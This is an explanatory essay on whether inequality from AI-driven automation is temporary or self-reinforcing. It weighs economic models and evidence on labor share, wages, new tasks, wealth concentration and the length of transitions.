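# Is inequality from automation temporary or self-reinforcing?

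## What the objection claims and what "temporary" can mean

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do. It changes the earnings of workers, some of whom lose their jobs or have to take worse ones, and of the people who own the machines. Economists have argued about both effects since the Industrial Revolution. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because it extends automation to office work, programming and research, and may eventually extend it to nearly every job.

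The current fear is that the owners of AI systems, and of the chips, data centers and robots that go with them, will make lasting gains while most people lose both their income and their bargaining power. In Silicon Valley this is called the "permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun described the idea in The New York Times in April 2026. *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, in City Journal, quotes its core claim that people have "a limited window of time to build wealth" before machines can fully replace human labor, after which everyone stays in their current class. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Sun linked the belief to the rush of talent into a few AI labs. People there think that anyone without "literal equity in frontier AI" will later have no economic leverage, the power workers have because employers need their work. Sun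 reports this belief more than she shares it, and notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect the scenario.

The usual reply to fears that automation will concentrate wealth permanently is that the disruption is temporary. We call this the transition objection. John Maynard Keynes made an early version of it in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

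Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimate in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that AI will displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, or 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. In the past, each percentage point of productivity growth from technology raised the US unemployment rate by about 0.3 points, and the effect tended to vanish after two years. Briggs and Dong expect generative AI to raise labor productivity by about 15 percent. If that takes ten years, productivity would grow by roughly 1.5 points a year, and unemployment would rise by a little under half a point if the past pattern held, close to the half point they published. By June 2026 Briggs had raised the displacement estimate to 9 percent, or 15 million people over a decade, but he told a Goldman Sachs podcast that new kinds of work would provide more than enough jobs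 to reabsorb them.

The forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. Briggs says in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that the effects are "much larger" if adoption comes early in the decade rather than evenly across it. The forecast also assumes that people remain useful in production. In a passage quoted in *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, the Goldman economists doubt that unemployment will rise permanently "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some parts of production. That condition is reasonable for the next few years, but it may well fail under full automation, when machines can do all economically valuable work, and this is the scenario that the permanent-underclass story is about.

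*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues the same case more forcefully. It treats the idea of a permanent underclass as an instance of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. Farming employed about a third of American workers early in the twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017, and the workers who left went into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. The firm concedes that there will be "painful transitions". To the worry that a few people will become fantastically rich, it replies that they "will need to spend their money somewhere", which creates service jobs. That reply addresses employment, but the worry is about wealth. A rich family's spending supports other people's jobs, but its fortune shrinks only if the family spends more than the fortune earns.

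Many academic economists hold a more guarded version and would rather discuss the transition than the end point. In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab says the pressing question is "how painful is it going to be?" In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects technology to create more jobs than it destroys in the long run, as it has before, but warns that the harm to displaced workers can be "large and persistent". Anton Korinek, an economist who studies full automation, disagrees in the Times article. He says the safety net exists to carry people through temporary shocks, and this one "might actually be a more permanent shock".

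A forecast of how painful the transition will be leaves open what comes afterwards. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes the hopeful outcome as a period of adjustment and then "a new, stable equilibrium" of people working with AI, but a stable equilibrium can still be very unequal.

### Jobs, wages, shares and wealth

Unemployment, low wages, a low labor share and concentrated wealth may each be temporary or lasting. The labor share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and companies. The net capital share subtracts depreciation first, since part of what capital earns only pays for replacing worn-out equipment. These shares divide one year's income, whereas wealth is the stock of assets people have built up or inherited over many years,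 so it can stay concentrated long after the labor market has recovered.

A small example shows how the four can differ. Suppose an economy has 100 people, all working, and a total income of 100. Labor gets 60 percent, so each person earns a wage of 0.6. Ten people own 60 percent of the capital and the other ninety own the rest. Machines then put ten people out of work, and a few years later all ten have found new jobs. Total income has doubled to 200 and labor's share has fallen to 45 percent, so the wage is now 0.9, 50 percent higher than before. Capital income has risen from 40 to 110, and the ten large owners now own 75 percent of the capital because they saved most of their capital income while the others spent theirs. Unemployment is back where it started, but the large owners' share of all income, counting both wages and capital income, has risen from 30 percent to 46 percent, and the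 recovery in jobs will not reverse that increase.

The numbers are invented, but recent American history has some of the same pattern. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that the US labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, while average wages grew. The wage is the labor share multiplied by output per hour, so it can rise while the share falls if output per hour grows enough. Autor and Kausik also estimate that the falling share itself accounted for about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the technology that lowered the share also raised output. That estimate deserves less weight than the observation that wages rose while the labor share fell, because it relies on a formula containing the logarithm of capital per hour worked, whose value changes with the units used to measure capital. The estimate also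 assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik point out that if firms took a larger share by using market power, wages would fall with the labor share.

They also expect a falling labor share to widen inequality of both income and wealth, because so few people own much capital. Barr reports that the bottom half of US households currently hold less than 3 percent of wealth, while the top tenth hold 59 percent and the top thousandth hold 15 percent. If ownership were spread evenly, a shift of income from labor to capital would do little to the distribution between households, because each would gain as an owner about what it lost as a worker. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (May 2026) models this offset, so a household can lose labor income and still gain overall through its claims on capital.

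One can therefore accept most of the transition objection on jobs and reject it on wealth. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, takes roughly this position. He thinks AI probably will not cause mass unemployment, but expects slower wage growth and a labor share that falls faster than before. The public debate is still mostly about jobs. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts the participants into alarmed, patient and excited camps, divided by two disputes, neither of which is about who owns the AI: how fast AI will progress and spread, and how strongly it will create new work.

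Even for wages, an average can hide losses that last decades for some workers. The economist Daron Acemoglu, speaking on the same Goldman Sachs podcast as Briggs, noted that since about 1980 the US economy has created fewer new jobs for workers without a college degree than it did before. Over that period, he said, their wages have stagnated or fallen, and the share of men among them with jobs has dropped.

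### Persistent and self-reinforcing inequality

Economists call the state an economy is heading toward, in which its shares and ratios no longer change, a steady state. Suppose a country builds 20 machines a year and 5 percent of its machines wear out annually. The stock settles at 400, where 20 machines wear out each year and 20 replace them. If the country begins to build 30 a year, the stock climbs toward 600. This climb, called the transition path, is slow. After fourteen years the stock has covered only about half the distance. In an economy that keeps growing, the steady state is balanced growth, in which output, capital and wages all rise at constant rates while the shares stay the same.

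The transition objection assumes that automation moves the economy from one steady state to another. Even if it does, inequality may be higher in the new steady state than in the old. Inequality that rises and then stays at the higher level is persistent. Calling it self-reinforcing is a stronger claim, because it means that the present level of inequality makes it grow further, for instance because richer people save a larger fraction of their income or earn better returns. Inequality of this kind keeps growing unless something else stops it.

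The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In a population of two groups, with equal holdings inside each, it is the richer group's share of the wealth minus its share of the people. In the example of the 100 workers, the wealth Gini rose from 0.50 (60 percent minus 10 percent) to 0.65. Persistent inequality would mean that it stays near 0.65, while self-reinforcing inequality would mean that it keeps rising toward 1.

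*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) illustrates the persistent case. It models an automating economy in which some households earn better returns on their wealth than others, year after year. Without redistributive taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, with the richest 1 percent holding about 24 percent of the wealth. Wealth doesn't concentrate further because wage earners keep saving and buying shares, and households that die are replaced by new ones with little wealth. Wossnig took the spread of returns from data on real households and checked the result against the concentration that rich countries already have, so the 0.63 is not a forecast. The role of wages matters more here than the figure itself. If automation reduced wages to very little, the saving that limits concentration would disappear too.

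An example of compound interest in Keynes's essay fits oddly with his calm about unemployment. Queen Elizabeth I had about £40,000 left from her share of the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580, and she invested it in foreign trade. Keynes calculated that at 3¼ percent compound interest, this sum would have grown to roughly £4 billion by 1930, about the value of all Britain's foreign investments. He used the example to show how rich everyone might become, but it also shows how much an early stake can be worth to whoever holds it.

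Compound growth makes inequality self-reinforcing only if large fortunes grow faster than total wealth. A fortune that grows at 5 percent a year while total wealth grows at 3 percent doubles its share of the total in about 36 years. If the fortune also grew at 3 percent, its share would stay the same. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would create a lasting gap between the two growth rates, so inequality would increase without end.

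### The elasticity of substitution

Whether capital can keep accumulating without losing its value depends largely on how well it can replace labor. Trammell and Patel use hammers and hands to illustrate the older situation. When there are more hammers than people to swing them, an extra hammer is worth little, and hands become worth more. If robots can swing the hammers, an extra hammer can be useful without an extra worker.

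Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. Capital and labor are gross complements, like hammers and hands, if σ is below one, and gross substitutes if it is above one.

The standard way to work out the consequences is a production function with constant elasticity, in which σ stays the same however much capital there is. Assume competitive markets, so that capital and labor each earn what the last unit adds to output. When capital per worker grows by some factor, the return on a unit of capital, relative to the wage, changes by that factor raised to the power −1/σ. There is also more capital to earn the return. Multiplying the two effects gives the change in capital income relative to labor income:

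capital income ÷ labor income changes by (growth of capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

In this example, capital initially gets 40 percent of income and labor gets 60 percent. Capital per worker then rises tenfold, with technology otherwise unchanged.

| σ | Capital income ÷ labor income, multiplied by | New capital share | Wage, multiplied by | Return per unit of capital, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
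| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6% | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 68% | 1.9 | 0.59 |

With σ at 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but a much smaller share of income, because the return on each unit has fallen sharply. With σ at 2, they receive more than two thirds of all income. Wages rise in all three cases. With σ at 2 they nearly double even as labor's share drops from 60 to 32 percent, so someone who looked only at pay would miss the shift toward owners.

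Thomas Piketty's well-known prediction in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that owners of capital will take a growing share of income, depends on the same condition on σ, as the economist Devesh Raval explains. Autor and Kausik cite past estimates of σ between 0.5 and 1.5, and their own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, both below one. These figures describe economies whose machines mostly needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that, in its model, an expansion of AI raises wages and lowers the labor share as long as the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above one and below an upper bound. The paper's calibration falls within that range. The table considers only more capital of the existing kind, but automation also lets machines do tasks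 they could not do before, which can push wages down.

The value of σ also does not determine how much capital there will be. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts its return by about 98 percent, and few people would keep saving at such a low return. That amount depends on capital supply too, meaning how much capital savers provide at each rate of return. This supply is perfectly elastic if savers will provide any amount at one fixed return. In that case, a technology that makes capital more profitable draws in new investment until the return falls back to its original level, so existing owners cannot keep a higher one. If savers respond weakly, the return stays higher and existing owners keep the gain.

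People who agree on a forecast of the unemployment rate can therefore still disagree about how long the transition will last compared with a working life, and about where wages, the labor share and the concentration of wealth will settle. They can also disagree about whether anything limits that concentration, such as a shortage of labor, falling returns or heirs who spend what they inherit. Taxes and transfers could change the outcome at almost any point, so people can also disagree about who will control policy once a small group owns most of the machines.

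## The case that the disruption is temporary

The amount of work in an economy is not fixed, as critics of the lump-of-labor fallacy point out, but technology can still reduce the demand for workers. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) explains that labor demand rises in proportion to productivity only if labor's share of income stays constant. In the United States, that share has not stayed constant. Anyone who thinks the disruption is temporary therefore needs a reason to expect the labor share to recover after machines have pushed it down.

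Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give the best-known reason to think the disruption is temporary in *The Race between man and machine* (2018). In their model, automation makes it more profitable to invent new kinds of work for people.

### Old tasks and new tasks

The model divides production into a range of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. With 100 tasks, for example, machines might do the first 40 and people the other 60. Automation moves the boundary up as machines take over task 41, then task 42. New tasks appear at the top, where people have the greatest advantage, and each one replaces the oldest task at the bottom, which a machine was doing, so the total stays at 100.

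*The Race between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2015) describes how railroads replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dock workers during the Second Industrial Revolution, while the same technologies created work for engineers, machinists, repairmen, conductors and modern managers.

If every task takes an equal part of total spending, the labor share is the fraction of tasks that people do, here 60 percent. When machines take over ten tasks, it falls to 50 percent, and ten new tasks bring it back to 60. The labor share can therefore fall quickly. This is hard to explain with the production function in the previous section, where machines replace labor gradually across the whole economy, though they can replace labor completely in a single task. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone monopoly AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city, and Autor and colleagues report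 that the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade of the change.

Wages can fall too. When the labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent, output per worker has to rise by 20 percent to keep the wage from falling. Suppose machines can do the ten tasks at half the cost of workers. With no additional capital, output rises by only 5 percent because the existing machines have to cover more tasks. The wage then falls by about 12 percent.

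### Why cheaper labor encourages new tasks

Nothing so far guarantees that the ten new tasks will arrive. Acemoglu and Restrepo derive them from the profit motive. Firms can direct research toward automating existing tasks or inventing new ones, and the payoff to each depends on the cost of labor relative to machines. Suppose a machine that costs $40,000 a year replaces a worker who costs $50,000, saving the firm $10,000. If competition from displaced workers lowers pay to $45,000, the saving falls to $5,000, while a new service that needs one worker becomes $5,000 cheaper to offer. A burst of automation therefore makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable.

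Under certain conditions, the model has a balanced growth path on which automation and new tasks advance at the same pace and the labor share stays constant. This path is stable, so if automation runs ahead by chance, research shifts toward new tasks until the labor share and employment return to their old levels. Employment recovers with the labor share because, in the model, more people work when wages are high relative to income from capital. In their 2015 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that a long period of rapid automation might be "a prelude to a new phase of new technologies favoring labor".

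If automation becomes permanently easier to invent relative to new tasks, more research goes into automation from then on. The same incentives eventually stop the decline in the labor share and employment, but both settle at lower levels than before. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages, the economy moves to full automation. In the model, this happens when savers are patient enough to accept a low long-run return, which makes machines cheaper than people in every task, including new ones.

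AI resembles the lasting change more than the chance burst, because it lowers the cost of automating one task after another. It may also make new tasks easier to invent, and the model's prediction depends on the balance between these two effects. Still, although the model is the standard formal defense of the transition objection, it probably implies that AI will cause the labor share to settle at a lower level.

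Acemoglu and Restrepo qualify their conclusions more carefully than many people who cite them. They write that there is "no guarantee" that the incentive to create new tasks is powerful enough. They also show that the market tends to automate too much even when it corrects itself. Some workers earn more than the minimum for which they would do the job, and a firm that replaces them counts the whole wage as a saving. For society, the extra pay was only a transfer from the firm to the worker, so eliminating it saves no resources. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018), they add that excessive automation and a mismatch between workers' skills and the new technologies slow the adjustment. The stability result gives no timescale for that adjustment. It also doesn't cover wealth, because the model has a single representative household that owns all the capital.

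Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy gives an idea of how much income is at stake. With new tasks that fully balance automation, the labor share dips as AI spreads and then settles at about 60 percent. Without new tasks, it settles at about 40 percent. Wossnig assumes that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones, so total output hardly differs between the two cases, and the gap is almost entirely a transfer of a fifth of national income between workers and owners. The strength of new tasks is an input to the simulation, so the results give no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

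### How investment can raise wages

Wages can recover even if no new tasks appear. In the example, the return on capital rises by 31 percent immediately after automation, because the same machines are now useful for more tasks. If capital supply is perfectly elastic, new investment then brings the return back to its original level.

| | Before | Right after automation | After investment |
|---|---|---|---|
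| Capital | 100 | 100 | 172 |
| Return per unit of capital | 100 | 131 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 105 | 138 |
| Wage | 100 | 88 | 115 |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Owners cannot keep a higher return, so the productivity gain goes to workers, and the wage ends 15 percent above its starting point. The labor share stays at 50 percent. Owners earn the old return on a much larger stock of capital, so their total income rises by 72 percent.

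Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a general version of this result. With one kind of good and one kind of worker, the argument takes two lines. Let w be the wage, L the number of workers, K the capital stock, r the interest rate, δ (delta) the rate of depreciation, and θ (theta) the level of technology. If doubling all inputs doubles output, and firms compete, workers receive whatever remains after paying for capital:

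wL = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ)K

Now let technology improve. Firms will use more or less capital, but the last unit of capital adds exactly as much to output as it costs, so that adjustment cancels out. What remains is

L × (change in w) = the extra output from better technology with the same inputs

which is positive. Workers receive the whole gain, whatever form the technology takes. The interest rate has to stay constant, however. If it rises, the extra interest on the whole capital stock comes out of the workers' gain and may exceed it. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason why technology would raise the interest rate in the long run, but they leave the possibility open.

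With many goods and many kinds of workers, the average real wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. Even if that condition fails, at least one type of worker must gain, though most workers may lose. If people can move freely between occupations, so that relative wages stay fixed, every type of worker gains. Caselli and Manning consider free movement a fair approximation of the long run, since employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. But they have in mind people choosing an occupation at the start of a career, and a displaced worker of fifty has far less choice.

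Caselli and Manning's theorem compares steady states and omits the transition. It also assumes that labor is the main input whose supply cannot grow. If robots needed a scarce rare earth, the gains could go to whoever owned the deposits. Technology could also lower wages by letting firms charge higher markups. If robots became identical to people or better, labor would no longer be a fixed input. In that steady state, wages and prices would both fall to zero, which Caselli and Manning call "total abundance". They say their static method is poorly suited to this case, so their result is weakest in the scenario that most worries people who believe in a permanent underclass.

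Acemoglu's *Capital and Wages* (2024) questions another step, the claim that more capital raises wages. Standard models give this result on the assumption that accumulating capital does not change which technologies firms develop and use. If abundant capital encourages firms to develop technologies that replace labor, wages may not rise.

The recovery of wages through investment could also hinder the recovery of the labor share through new tasks. New tasks become attractive when labor is cheap compared with machines, but in the last column of the table the wage has risen and the cost of capital has not. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume conditions under which the incentive to create new tasks survives. It helps that people's advantage over machines increases along the row of tasks, so automating each further task saves less. If AI makes the next task about as easy to automate as the last, the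 self-correction weakens and can even reverse.

### Whether less skilled workers catch up

An average wage can rise while the pay of less skilled workers falls. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the 2015 model to include two levels of skill. Automation takes tasks from less skilled workers, and the new tasks go first to skilled ones, so both initially widen the pay gap. Over time the new tasks become standardized, and less skilled workers learn to do them. This limits wage inequality in the long run, though inequality may rise considerably during the transition.

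Autor and colleagues find part of this pattern in American census data for 1940 and 1950 and survey data for 2011 to 2023. They classify a job as new work if the Census Bureau has recently added its title to the list of occupations. New work pays more than older work in the same detailed occupation and industry, and younger and more educated people are more likely to do it. The pay premium is smaller for older titles, as one would expect if more people acquire the expertise over time.

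However, standardization also shrinks the extra pay workers earn from new work, because that pay depends on the expertise being scarce. This reduces inequality between workers, but keeping labor's earnings high relative to capital's requires a steady supply of new work.

*The Rise of the Machines* (Hémous and Olsen, 2022) models an economy in which low-skilled workers never catch up. Firms can automate, which replaces low-skilled workers and makes high-skilled workers more productive, or invent new products, which raises demand for both groups. An earlier version of the paper describes three phases. At first, low-skilled labor is so cheap that firms automate little, and inequality and the labor share are stable. As new products push up low-skilled wages, automation becomes worthwhile and accelerates, so the pay gap widens and the labor share falls. In the last phase, the mix of automation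 and new products stabilizes, but low-skilled wages still grow more slowly than the economy.

New products therefore reduce the effect of automation but don't undo it. Low-skilled wages may fall for a time during the second phase, as Olsen and Hemous show in a 2014 conference version, although long-run wage growth for these workers is zero or positive. Small differences in growth add up over time, so if low-skilled pay grew by 1 percent a year and the economy by 2 percent, after 70 years low-skilled pay would have doubled but fallen by half relative to average income.

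High wages encourage automation in both models, but the other kind of innovation has different effects. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks restore the share of income that labor lost to automation, and standardization opens those tasks to all workers. In Hémous and Olsen's model, no such process restores the relative position of the low-skilled. Fitted to the United States, their model reproduces the actual paths of the labor share, labor productivity and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. The American record is therefore compatible with a model in which the rise in wage inequality is not temporary, though a good fit to the past does not prove that the gap will keep widening.

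### The evidence on new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo's main evidence for new tasks comes from job titles. The United States added roughly 50 million jobs between 1980 and 2015. About 60 percent of them correspond to the additional growth of occupations with new job titles over those without any. In 2000, for instance, about 70 percent of the jobs and tasks of the million computer software developers were new since the 1990 census.

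The 2015 draft contains an earlier version of the calculation. An occupation whose share of new titles was one percentage point higher at the start of a decade grew about 0.44 percent faster over that decade. Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated how much employment would have grown without this advantage, and attributed 29 percent of job growth in the 1980s and 77 percent in the 1990s to new work. That is a wide range for adjacent decades. The causation may also run from growth to new titles, because the Census Bureau adds a title only when enough people report it.

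*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) does more to separate cause from effect. It compares the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks workers perform. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing apparatus matches the work of mail handlers. A patent counts as augmentation if it resembles what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches the occupation that includes fingernail technicians, a title the census added in 2000. To get closer to causation, the study uses breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents in each occupation.

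"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that most Americans now work in job specialties that appeared after 1940. It finds that technologies that augmented workers led to new work and higher employment in the occupations they affected, whereas automation reduced employment and did not generate new work. These findings support the premise that new tasks can offset automation, but they give less support to the claim that automation itself leads to new tasks. They don't refute that claim, however. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation encourages firms to create new tasks by lowering the cost of labor across the whole economy, so automation in one occupation could lead to new work in another, which a comparison between occupations would miss.

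Autor and colleagues find that automation has reduced labor demand more strongly since 1980 than in the previous four decades, while the benefits of augmentation have not grown. They caution that their measures are too imprecise for a definitive conclusion. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A clerk or machinist who loses a job today is therefore less likely to find new work at similar pay than one who lost a job in 1960, and standardization has not closed that gap.

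New work also depends on demand. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the emergence of new work in the most exposed occupations. By contrast, building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid and more specialized jobs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of the 2026 study. Automation can increase demand for products by making them cheaper, but if it mainly reduces the incomes of people who would have bought them, it may hold back the creation of new work.

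We have less evidence on new work under AI. New titles take years to appear in the census list, which added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) points to new roles such as prompt engineer and AI ethicist, but the existence of a title is little evidence of how many people hold it. Employers may also keep a title and change the job, a distinction made in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which notes that firms can rewrite job descriptions and move workers toward activities that AI complements. A count of new titles would miss such changes, so it could understate how much new work AI is creating.

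### When AI can learn the new tasks

In the 1950s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which engines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply in their 2015 draft that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. That assumption was reasonable for machines built for one purpose, but it is much less secure for AI systems that can learn many kinds of work, including work that did not exist when their developers designed them.

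How long people keep a new task matters as much as how often new tasks appear. Suppose new tasks replace two of an economy's 100 tasks each year, and people do each new task for 30 years before a machine takes over. People then do 60 tasks at any time. If AI learns each new task within five years, they do only ten, and the labor share falls from 60 to 10 percent even though new tasks appear at the same rate. To keep the share at 60 percent, new tasks would have to appear six times as fast. Software development was mostly new work in 2000, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* lists coding among the activities AI can now assist or automate.

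*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one way machines might catch up in every task. Machines become more productive as data accumulate, and at the boundary of automation they improve fast enough to keep taking over more tasks. In the limit, the economy is fully automated and capital receives all income, even when tasks are gross complements and cheaper automated output would normally shift spending toward the work people still do.

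Defenders of the premise can reply that a machine will replace people at a task only if it is also cheaper. Because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, an AI system could be better than people at everything and still leave them the tasks in which its lead is smallest, since its time is more valuable elsewhere. Restrepo tests this reply in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

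The outcome for a task depends on whether growth requires it. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. Energy production, logistics and scientific research are likely examples. If only people did one of these tasks, compute would keep expanding the supply of everything else, and the human task would become scarcer and more expensive until it was worth using compute to do it. All bottleneck work is therefore eventually automated, although people may continue to do some of it alongside machines. Comparative advantage does not keep these tasks exclusive to people, because a large enough trading partner gains by producing both goods.

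If all work is of this kind, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human labor, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Workers earn A × H in total, which is the value of the compute they save. Suppose H is 100 units. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, they receive 1 percent, although their wages have not changed. As compute grows, the labor share approaches zero.

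Restrepo nevertheless finds grounds for optimism about jobs. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he writes that advanced AI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". In his analysis, wages remain positive and on average exceed wages before AI reached this level, since compute is costly and human work still saves some of it. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples. Machines may never take over some of these jobs because the compute has better uses.

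This is a good answer to the fear that people will have nothing left to do, but it does not show that the labor share will recover. In Restrepo's model, even the jobs that machines never take pay less than the cost of automating them, so they cannot keep wages growing forever. People keep working, and their pay may be higher than it is today, but eventually almost all additional income goes to whoever owns the compute.

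## How long a transition can last

Automation may leave workers worse off for decades even if it eventually raises wages. Caselli and Manning's theorem gives no timescale for the rise, and Goldman Sachs' estimate of a two-year recovery is for unemployment, not wages. Wages can take much longer to recover because they depend on how quickly savers build new capital. If the recovery takes forty years, someone whose wages fall at 25 will reach retirement before it is complete.

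### Why wages fall before they rise

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) follows wages through the whole transition. Its model has two kinds of capital. Robots, which include computers and AI, do the same work as people. Traditional capital, such as buildings and conventional machinery, makes both people and robots more productive. Workers spend everything they earn, and a separate group of capitalists does all the saving.

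*Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2016) explains the transition in plain language, using the example of a warehouse. When robots improve, they add to the supply of labor while the number of warehouses stays the same, so wages fall. Capitalists respond to the higher profits by buying robots, and at first they pay for some of them by investing less in warehouses, which lowers wages further. But a warehouse is more useful when robots can stock its shelves, so investment in warehouses later picks up, and wages recover as demand for workers grows.

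The initial fall is likely but not certain. It depends on two elasticities of substitution: one between robots and people, and one between traditional capital and the work that robots and people do together. Wages fall at first if

elasticity between robots and people > (elasticity between traditional capital and work) ÷ (traditional capital's share of income)

In the base case, the right-hand side is 0.5 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.4. Berg and colleagues know of no direct estimate of the elasticity between robots and people, but a rough calculation from American data for 1967 to 2013 gives 2.1. They use values of 2.5 and above because they expect future robots to replace people more easily than past computers did.

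As Caselli and Manning explain, wages rise in the long run because capitalists keep investing until returns are back to normal, which leaves the productivity gain to workers. At the start of the model, income from robots makes up 4 percent of national income and wages make up 61 percent. If robots become 10 percent more productive, production costs fall by 0.4 percent and wages end up about 0.7 percent higher (0.4 ÷ 0.61).

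### How long wages stay low

In a fairly optimistic scenario, the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive, with most of the improvement in the first fifteen years. Traditional capital shrinks by 4 percent in the first five years and takes fourteen years to return to its starting level. Wages take twenty years to return to theirs. In the long run wages rise by 24 percent, but output rises by 71 percent, so labor's share of income falls from 61 to 44 percent.

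Despite their eventual gain, workers lose the equivalent of about 1 percent of their initial consumption over the whole path, while capitalists gain the equivalent of 24 percent. This calculation discounts the future at 6 percent a year, so wages several decades away count for little. Someone who cared equally about every generation would probably judge the transition worthwhile for workers, even though most of the people who lose from it would not be around for the gain.

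In a second version of the model, robots can perform only some tasks, and people can move into the others freely and without retraining. The low-wage phase lasts longer in this version in most of the runs that compare the two, partly because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and push down the pay there. The table gives results for this second version.

| Elasticity between robots and people | Other assumptions | Deepest wage cut | Years below the starting wage |
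|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Savers and firms respond faster, and capital replaces labor more easily | 1.4% | 12 |
| 2.5 | Base case | 5.3% | 27 |
| 5 | Base case | 20.6% | 38 |
| 5 | Firms adjust their investment much faster | 36.0% | 24 |
| 5 | Traditional capital replaces labor more easily | 14.8% | 51 |

The 12-year result depends on several favorable assumptions holding at once. In one other run, with an elasticity of 2.5, wages never fall, but they hardly rise at first. Berg and colleagues consider transitions of 20 to more than 50 years typical.

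AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, which could shorten the transition. Finance & Development (2025), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, notes that computing raised productivity much faster than steam did in its early decades. In the model, when firms adjust their investment faster, the low-wage phase shrinks from 38 years to 24, but the deepest wage cut grows from 21 to 36 percent because the number of robots also grows faster.

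Making people easier to replace involves a similar trade-off. Raising the elasticity of substitution from 2.5 to 5 makes the slump longer and deeper but increases the long-run wage gain from 20 to 71 percent. At an elasticity of 10, with robots only 50 percent more productive than at the start, the low-wage phase lasts 142 years, so no one alive when the transition begins would live to see wages recover.

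If robots can replace people perfectly, wages never recover, because an employer will not pay a worker more than the cost of a robot that does the same work. If a robot costs $20,000 a year and replaces one person, the wage cannot exceed $20,000. If a better robot costs $30,000 and replaces two people, the limit drops to $15,000. New warehouses still increase the demand for labor, but capitalists meet it with more robots, so human labor never becomes scarce. In Berg and colleagues' simulation of this case, wages end 13 percent below their starting level while output keeps growing and labor's share approaches zero.

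### When robots replace only less skilled workers

In a third version, robots replace less skilled workers and make skilled workers more productive. Less skilled workers usually fare worse in the long run than in the short run. Their wages end 26 to 56 percent lower, even though total output rises by 30 to 105 percent. Their share of national income falls from 31 percent to between 8 and 18 percent. Skilled wages rise by 56 to 157 percent. The average wage still recovers, as Caselli and Manning's theorem implies, but skilled workers receive all of the gain.

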